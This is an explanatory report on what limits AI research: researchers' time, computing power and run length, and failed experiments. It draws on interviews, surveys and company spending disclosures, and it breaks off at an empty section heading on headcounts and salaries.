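# Bottlenecks in AI research: expertise, computing time and failed experiments

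## What an AI research programme needs and where it can be held up

AI research is the search for better ways to build AI systems. Most of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing and that companies then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The research needs skilled people to think of changes and code them, though many of the changes they try fail. It also needs computing power, or compute, because the dependable way to test a change is to train a model with it and measure the result. This takes time, since a single training run can last for weeks.

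A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. AI systems can now do much of the human work in AI research, which makes it pressing to know whether the bottleneck is people, computing power or time.

### From an idea to a released model

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI and asked them to describe a typical day. Their accounts fit a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result. A bug or an odd result that needs its own investigation starts a smaller loop within the main one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use nearly the same stages, so the outline still holds after the arrival of AI coding tools, even if the division of labour has changed.

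One of the eight had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, which is a convenient example to follow. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. A sparse version relates each word to only some of the others, which reduces the arithmetic but may lose information.

The proposal takes almost no computing. Someone reads the literature, suspects that the saving will outweigh the loss, and argues for trying it. Six of Owen's interviewees stressed how important this stage is, though it seemed to take little dedicated time. If a proposal is held up, it is waiting for a decision by whoever allocates people and chips, or for the result of an earlier experiment.

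Next, someone has to write the new attention mechanism into an existing program and get it to run. In 2024 this step took the most time, and one interviewee put debugging at about 70% of coding time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Delays can now come after the code is finished, when a person has to review it.

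The researcher then trains two small models on the same data, one with the old attention and one with the new, and compares their loss, a measure of how badly each predicts text it has not seen. This test may need only a few chips and can give a result within hours. The people in Owen's sample who worked at this scale barely mentioned running experiments as a separate task.

If an idea gets a good result, the team tests it on a scaling ladder, a series of runs at increasing model sizes used to predict whether the change will work at full size. If each of four rungs takes ten times the computing of the one below, the top rung uses 90% of the total. The queue for machines begins to matter at this stage. One interviewee kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and their time slots, and filling it in was a noticeable part of the job. Another described launching batches of runs and then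 making sure none failed midway.

Before committing its largest cluster, a company usually runs a near-frontier experiment, a trial that is a substantial fraction of the size of the largest training run of the time. The trial combines sparse attention with other changes that have passed their own scaling ladders. Changes that help separately can interfere with each other, and software that runs on a hundred chips can fail on ten thousand. At this stage, engineers who know the cluster matter as much as the person who had the idea, and everyone has to wait for one or two long jobs to finish.

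The final training run produces the version that the company releases. It often lasts weeks or months, with thousands of chips splitting the work of each step and exchanging results before the next. Staff watch for hardware faults and signs that learning has gone wrong, which Chan and colleagues describe as tricky work that relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. Other researchers can't use those chips during the run.

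The team evaluates the model throughout, but most evaluation happens once it is finished. Staff and automated tests check its skill and look for unsafe behaviour. Staff also look for patterns in its errors. One interviewee described tracing most of a model's failures on a subtask to a single behaviour. If the results are poor, the team trains the model further or returns to the start of the loop. If sparse attention has got this far, it reaches the public as one change among many.

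### How researchers count computing

Computing is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, data generation and trial runs. R&D compute also includes final training runs. Neither term covers the computing that serves customers. The cost that people quote for a model is often the cost of its final run alone, so it leaves out research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that most of the spending on R&D compute at three companies went on something other than the final training runs of released models. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, similarly wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that companies own many more chips than their headline models needed, and that the extra chips go to developing ideas and sometimes to larger models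 that are not ready or "needed more than one try to get right".

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money with a formula that also shows where time goes:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges they assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on these chips needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. On 2,000 chips, it takes 23 days. Experiments tend to achieve lower utilisation than final training runs because of waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar spent on research usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training.

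A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as multiplying the computing power by some factor. Amodei gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which lets a company spend $5 million to reach a coding score that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers, often around 1.2, sometimes around 2, and occasionally around 10.

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one measure, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and sparse attention multiplies efficiency by 1.5 while better selection of training data multiplies it by 2. Effective compute is then 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed three times as much compute to produce an equally good model. This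 calculation assumes that both multipliers hold at that scale and don't interfere with each other.

### Too few machines, or too long a run

When researchers complain of a shortage of compute, they may mean that the machines cannot run all the experiments people want, or that a single experiment takes weeks no matter how many others run at the same time.

With a second set of 2,000 chips, the company could run two experiments like the 23-day one above side by side, but the first answer would still arrive on day 23. Using all 4,000 chips for one run would bring the answer forward to day 12 at best. Adding chips can shorten a run only so far, because each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Chips also spend more of their time exchanging results as their number grows.

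Long runs slow research most when each result determines the next test. A team that must wait 23 days between decisions gets about fifteen rounds a year, however many machines it has. It can save some of that time by starting several possible follow-ups at once and discarding most of them, which wastes computing time but is sometimes worthwhile.

An AI research project can take much longer than its computing alone would require. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on model designs for about ten weeks, submitted roughly 150 jobs and used some 2,400 chip-hours. A hundred chips could do that much computing in a day. The agent shared its cluster with other users and committed each accepted hypothesis before going on, so queueing and the need to do steps in order presumably took up much of the remaining time.

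### Broken runs, bad ideas and ideas that do not scale

"The experiment failed" can also mean quite different things, and a shortage of people or of machines does not affect them equally.

Research can be held up when the machine or the code breaks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, working on the live incident, traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. Such breakdowns delay research and leave chips idle, and researchers learn nothing from them about whether the ideas under test were any good.

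One of Owen's interviewees considered code that runs without crashing but produces mathematically wrong results much harder to debug than code that visibly crashes. Another raised the same difficulty about work delegated to an AI agent. If the agent reports failure, it may be unclear whether the design doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. To find out, the researcher usually reduces the experiment to a single machine, checks it against a model known to train properly, and then restores the complications one at a time. This is slow, but a researcher who skips it may abandon a good idea because of a coding error.

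Sometimes an experiment fails because the idea does not work, even though the code is correct. For example, sparse attention might lose so much information that the model gets worse. The team still learns something and can move on. More machines would have produced the same result sooner, but a better choice of ideas might have made the experiment unnecessary.

An idea that works in small models but not in large ones is an expensive failure, because the team discovers the problem only after paying to train the larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing only on the smallest models can also lead a team to reject ideas that work in larger ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several well-known advances on small models and found that those that depend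 on large amounts of computing made the smallest models worse, but their effect improved as the models grew.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why testing a method takes so much computing. One test at any size would reveal a method's multiplier if it were the same at every size, but tracing a multiplier that changes with size takes tests at many sizes. Since nobody knows beforehand which sort of method they have, researchers have to test at a series of increasing sizes either way.

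How much large-scale testing this requires is disputed. A comment under the online post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that three of the largest advances in language models, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, were first found in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about seven orders of magnitude less than recent frontier runs use. On this view, careful small experiments need only predict which methods will work at full size, not how large the benefit will be. These cases are evidence that discovery doesn't need a giant cluster. But the history of successful methods leaves out those that worked in small experiments and later failed, which larger tests are meant to catch.

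### Why one input alone soon stops helping

In a hypothetical laboratory, ten researchers prepare 20 experiments a week and the machines can complete 20 a week. If the laboratory hires ten more people, 40 experiments are ready each week but only 20 can run. The new staff still help, because the group can pick the more promising half and design its tests more carefully, but a third and fourth group of ten would add much less. If the laboratory doubles its machines instead of its staff, it can run 40 experiments a week but has only 20 prepared. Larger tests and repeat runs will use the spare capacity for a while, but more machines do not supply anything new to test. In general, each input is only as useful as the other allows, and Tadepalli (2026) makes much the same point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Economic models and, above all, data are needed to establish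 how strictly this holds.

The time experiments take to run also limits the pace of research. Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, with six for thinking, coding and analysis and four for the runs. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the cycle takes 4.6 weeks, a little less than half as long as before. Even if AI made that part instantaneous, the cycle would still take four weeks. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit because human code review cannot keep up with the code being written.

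Forecasters care which input is scarce because a company can multiply research labour quickly by running more copies of an AI system, whereas more chips require factories, electricity and money, and a long training run still takes a long time. AI that does research could speed up progress a great deal within a short time if labour is the bottleneck, but if experiments are the bottleneck, it would mostly add to the number waiting to be run. The copies also run on chips, so they may compete with experiments for computing time. None of these limits is fixed, since better researchers, human or artificial, may find ways to learn more from smaller and shorter tests.

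This disagreement already affects estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute for them, and that part of the acceleration should then be credited to the added compute.

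## Surveys and interviews with AI researchers

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed several hundred AI researchers and found that they dropped projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of computing power. Later interviews with staff at leading AI companies suggest that computing power is the bigger constraint, but the interviewers spoke to different people and asked about a different situation.

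### The Georgetown survey of 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey for which CSET drew its sample from two lists. One held 27,172 authors with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. The other held 3,894 people in industry, whom the team found on LinkedIn through their job titles or their technical work at one of 46 AI start-ups. Pilot versions went to random samples of 500 people in late spring 2022, and the main survey followed in June, with a small follow-up in July. The team received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. The paper gives neither a response rate nor the number of invitations. If everyone on both lists was invited, the response rate was about 1.7%, so respondents may differ a good deal from non-respondents.

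Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities and 29% in industry. Computer vision was the most common field, slightly ahead of language, and many respondents worked on robotics. The respondents were a fair cross-section of AI researchers before ChatGPT, but probably few of them were building the largest language models.

CSET asked respondents to rate separately how important each of several factors had been to the success of their most significant project of the past five years. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings are weak evidence of scarcity, because a team can consider talent essential and already have enough of it.

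Asking researchers how they would spend more money comes closer to identifying a bottleneck. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. But these answers depend on what researchers already get for free. Most of the academics used on-site machines, which may cost a project nothing, so they had less reason to spend extra money on compute.

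Respondents also said how often in the past two years a shortage had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. While 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. A shortage of compute seems to have shrunk projects more often than it stopped them. The figures don't count projects that researchers never proposed because they lacked the compute. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

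The academics reported spending less on compute than people in industry, but the team found no significant difference in GPU-hours, the hours of chip time a project used. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a much faster one, so the two groups could still have differed greatly in the computing power they used. More academics than industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. Yet the two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

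Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about future access and more often changed their plans for lack of machines. The academics among them were the most worried. The paper suggests that people who like compute-intensive work may choose fields that require it. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but thought that this affected only a small minority of researchers. Writing in The Hill, Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's longer report on the survey, urged policymakers to respond to the whole field and not only to "a few important but anomalous language models". Most AI research now concerns such models, so the heavy users of 2022 are probably a better guide to the present than the average respondent.

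Respondents expected compute to matter less in the future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would over the next. The corresponding share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%.

### Chips in universities since then

Newer surveys give a clearer picture of the computing available to academics. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) includes a survey that asked academics how many chips of each class they could use and for how long, how satisfied they were, and what they could spend each month on rented computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports the results of a 2024 survey, apparently the same one. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The run in the previous section that took 23 days on 2,000 chips would take about 32 years on four chips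 of the same kind.

Some academics can use more chips than their laboratory owns. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, researchers often build prototypes on their laboratory's chips and then move to a shared campus cluster. Such a cluster typically has a few hundred data-centre chips, and researchers use an allocation of credits or hours to run jobs on it. A cluster of this size is enough for the smaller runs in a scaling ladder, but a near-frontier experiment needs far more chips.

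*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) combined publication records with a survey of people who write papers on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Institutions with more computing power tended to publish more, and the relationship was clearer when the researchers measured computing power in operations per second instead of number of GPUs. This supports the suspicion that CSET missed differences between universities and industry by measuring computing use in GPU-hours.

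More compute was also associated with more citations, although some groups with little compute wrote highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on language processing and reached the conclusion in its title. Neither pattern shows how much a given group would gain from more machines, since well-funded institutions also tend to attract strong researchers.

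### Eight researchers on automating their own work

Academics can say little about what limits a company with tens of thousands of chips. Owen's eight interviews, which supplied much of the previous section's account of the research loop, are somewhat more informative on this because three of the interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Of the others, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

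Owen asked eight AI researchers how far AI would automate their work within five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight expected coding and debugging to change first. The optimists seem to have been more accurate, at least about coding, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code less than two years later.

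They disagreed just as much about the time that automating a particular task would save. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, one participant estimated that an agent able to implement and test sparse attention unaided would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Three of the eight also described compute as an obstacle to automation itself, because a company might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models.

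### Nine hundred times the labour

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked about compute much more directly. In March 2024, they asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

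The interviewers asked each researcher how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take. The table's last column converts the answers about overall progress into multiples.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for ordinary progress | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5× to 3× |
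| 2 | 2× to 10× | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10×, falling to about 3× |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3×, rising to 5–10× |

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, puts the geometric mean of these answers at about 5. If progress rose as a fixed power of labour, a fivefold gain from 900 times the labour would mean each doubling of labour sped up research by only about 18%.

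Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for machines. They disagreed about what would happen later. Researcher 4's speed-up shrinks over longer periods, as it would if the easy improvements ran out first, while researcher 5's grows. One interviewee expected abundant labour to bring forward a change as large as the invention of the Transformer, after which there would be much more to explore.

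The interviewers then asked about ways to do more research with the same hardware. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. The gain would be smaller in large runs, because teams already remove most bugs at small scale. One researcher said that an experiment without coding errors can still test a misguided question, and thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal.

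Estimates of the gain from better experimental design ranged from 10% to fivefold. A sceptic said that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and one researcher argued that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could bring large gains.

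Two researchers thought that running experiments at smaller scale would save a great deal, and one of them put the gain at tenfold. A third expected only 5%. Small tests can miss methods that help only large models. An interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The researchers disagreed most about the allocation of people and chips, with answers from 5% to a hundredfold. Some thought companies already kept their GPUs busy and had worked hard to set priorities. One saw large losses from poor communication and teams doing work of doubtful value. AI workers could also stop unpromising runs early, or turn to work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning (brief further training for a particular purpose) and improving the software that guides a model through a task.

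When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's separate estimates together, the average was 14, well above the 5 that the same people gave directly. One reason is that most of the separate estimates referred only to the experimental part of a project. The savings also overlap, since if better planning makes an experiment unnecessary, there is no debugging time left to save on it. Still, a gap this large suggests that the researchers had no settled model of their own work.

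The scenario favours labour by giving the AI workers their own chips. But it also rules out using the new workforce to earn money and buy more compute, which several interviewees thought a company would likely do. Forethought adds that the interviewers found all five interviewees through their own professional networks, and that the interviewees' views probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

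### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found them through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so many had already thought about the subject.

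Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow. The researchers also discussed an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one, faster each time.

Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants thought that companies could overcome a shortage of compute through engineering, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. A researcher at a leading company instead called human time a "massive binding constraint", and expected it to disappear once models could judge their own answers. The conversations were loosely structured, so the counts don't measure how many participants held each view, and somebody who never mentioned compute may just have talked about something else.

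Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, because most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously.

The participants disagreed most clearly about what it would take to automate research. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and more sceptical participants noted that companies have investors to impress. Believers also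 tend to leave universities for these companies, so a person's employer may reflect their opinion as much as shape it.

They also split over whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such systems to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. In ten interviews, participants brought up the shortage of compute here too, because chips that serve customers cannot run research. One thought $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether fixed limits on it would work.

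### How much the best researchers add

These interviews were mostly about the quantity of research labour. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind about its quality. They asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best people instead of its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers.

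A real company's staff already includes its best people, so raising everyone else to their level would gain less than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would give half the improvement on a multiplicative scale, which is √6.25, or 2.5.

If the estimate is roughly right, companies are short of a particular kind of researcher, and hiring more people of median ability would not make up for it. A shortage of talent would also be harder to distinguish from a shortage of compute, since someone who picks better experiments gets more out of the same machines. Epoch AI calls such superior skill the naive explanation for the very high pay of top researchers. However, nobody has observed a company staffed entirely by its best people, and the estimate is weakly supported because it comes from only eight people, all friends of two forecasters.

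*Takeoff Forecast* also draws on two informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to speed up their research by a factor between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18, and thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 0.6 of their current speed. If compute were their only bottleneck, the answers should have been close to 10 and 0.1. But the respondents had presumably chosen projects to suit the compute they had, and Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute. They therefore lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for those companies, an adjustment they describe as speculative.

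### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. CSET asked about real projects with the staff and computing power available at the time. Forethought's interviewers asked about a scenario in which labour increased 900-fold while compute grew as usual, which would almost certainly make compute the scarce input. The same researcher could truthfully say that their current project needs another good engineer and that a company with unlimited engineers would be short of chips.

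The respondents also did very different work. A robotics researcher in 2022 might have needed data from physical machines and had little use for a large cluster, while someone training language models at a leading company may have seen experiments wait for computing time every day.

Estimates of how much AI helps with the same work depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects questions about speed to produce higher figures, because people use AI for tasks that would have taken them a long time but aren't very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Anthropic's staff have also estimated their own speed-up, and their answers may overstate the gain in value for the same reason.

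Very few people at leading AI companies have taken part in these surveys and interviews. The interviews by Owen, Forethought, and Field and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's survey, include at most 27 current or former employees of large AI companies, even if nobody took part twice. Many of them knew the people asking the questions, and the most recent interviews took place in September 2025.

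## Company accounts: spending on computing and on researchers

Company accounts show what a business bought, and unlike survey answers they don't depend on how a question was worded. But a company can spend heavily on something plentiful, so high spending on something isn't enough by itself to show that it is a bottleneck. AI developers also disclose little, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks to journalists and from the documents companies must file before selling shares to the public.

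### How much goes into released models

Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies is the best evidence on how R&D compute divides between exploration and final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

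MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed how much they spent on computing for R&D when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the models each company released, allowing for a delay of one quarter between the spending and the release.

Even the total for OpenAI is an estimate. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which put the year's training costs at $3 billion and research computing costs at $1 billion. The $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total was $6 billion and final runs accounted for 8% of it.

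The cost of a run is uncertain even when its size is known. Suppose GPT-4o, one of the models in the OpenAI estimate, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range. That is 20 times as much as the run in the earlier worked example, so at the same 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it needs about 22.5 million chip-hours and costs $45 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which together give a cost between $24 million and $112 million.

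GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimate of OpenAI's spending on final training runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster used to train it than about the training FLOP, so it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 chips by 90 to 165 days and by the hourly price. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total. With every input at its high end, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the year's spending on R&D compute. The 9.6% share for final runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but only a much larger error would make them the main expense.

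The MiniMax figure is less certain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs took 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed total covers fees to outside computing providers but not machines it owned.

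The other 77% to 90% paid for both successful and failed experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released, so not all of it was the cost of failure.

These are also shares of money, which equal shares of chip time if the hourly price is steady. Shares of calculation differ, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in research than in a final run. Suppose a company spends 10% of its chip time on final runs at 35% utilisation and 90% on research at 15%. The final runs then do about 21% of the arithmetic. The gap narrows if the final run includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, because that also leaves chips less busy. The share of chip time is probably more useful for studying bottlenecks, because nobody else can use a chip reserved for a stalled experiment.

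### Whether followers can skip the experiments

If AI companies spend most of their money finding out what works, a company that copies the leaders should be able to spend less. It could read their papers, hire their staff or train on their models' answers, and put a larger share of its budget into final training runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction. The share of its spending that went to final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and the share it spent on final runs was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends largely on the cost of Hailuo, which is uncertain. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are not enough to settle the question.

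The share may be a poor test anyway. A follower that runs half as many experiments and trains a model half as large saves a lot, but the ratio of spending between the two stays the same. Comparing what leader and follower spent to reach the same level of skill would be more informative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some evidence of this kind. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Followers seem to save on discovery, but they still have to get the method working and then wait for a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader makes further progress.

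### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend now

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Reported figures suggest that R&D and serving customers each used about half of the compute that year, so R&D compute would have cost over $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

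Leaked accounts for 2025 are consistent with this. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, they show that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These payments only approximate OpenAI's spending on computing, because it had other suppliers and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

Anthropic filed its listing document, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculated for Epoch AI that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. It spent $433 million in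 all of 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion, and more likely about $6 billion, on R&D compute in those six months, more than OpenAI's estimated total for all of 2024.

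It is less clear whether a company can simply buy more computing. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth in compute. By early November the company expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Supply can sometimes grow within months. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing in May and now expects that to reach $3.1 billion (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). But many of its contracts run for years and require minimum payments however much capacity it uses. Once it has signed them, much of the cost is fixed, though it can still change how well it uses the machines.

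### Computing against staff

Epoch AI has compared spending on computing and on people at the three companies with enough data. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Staff | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other costs) | – | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 314 |
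| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 312 |

MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on all its staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. Those staff include salespeople and administrators, so the ratio of R&D compute spending to researchers' pay must be even higher.

Epoch AI gives MiniMax's spending as $142 million for nine months, but the earlier comparison used Denain and Wu's figure of $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the twelve months, and final runs took less than 22.6% of the total. This would weaken the case that MiniMax skipped experiments.

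The Anthropic row comes from press reports of company projections, and actual spending was probably higher. The row assumes a loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation and similar charges, but the listing document shows an operating loss above $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Some of the difference may be share-based pay, which companies often leave out of their preferred measure of profit. If so, Epoch AI's estimate understates staff costs.

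In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to EconoTimes, so its costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of that, leaving about $8 billion for staff and everything else. Computing can take a much larger share of an individual team's costs. R&D World quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees".

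Only part of OpenAI's spending on staff is known. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Including that pay, costs were about $23.5 billion. Pay in shares made up about 11% of this, and cash salaries would add to the share spent on staff.

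### Headcounts, salaries and offers

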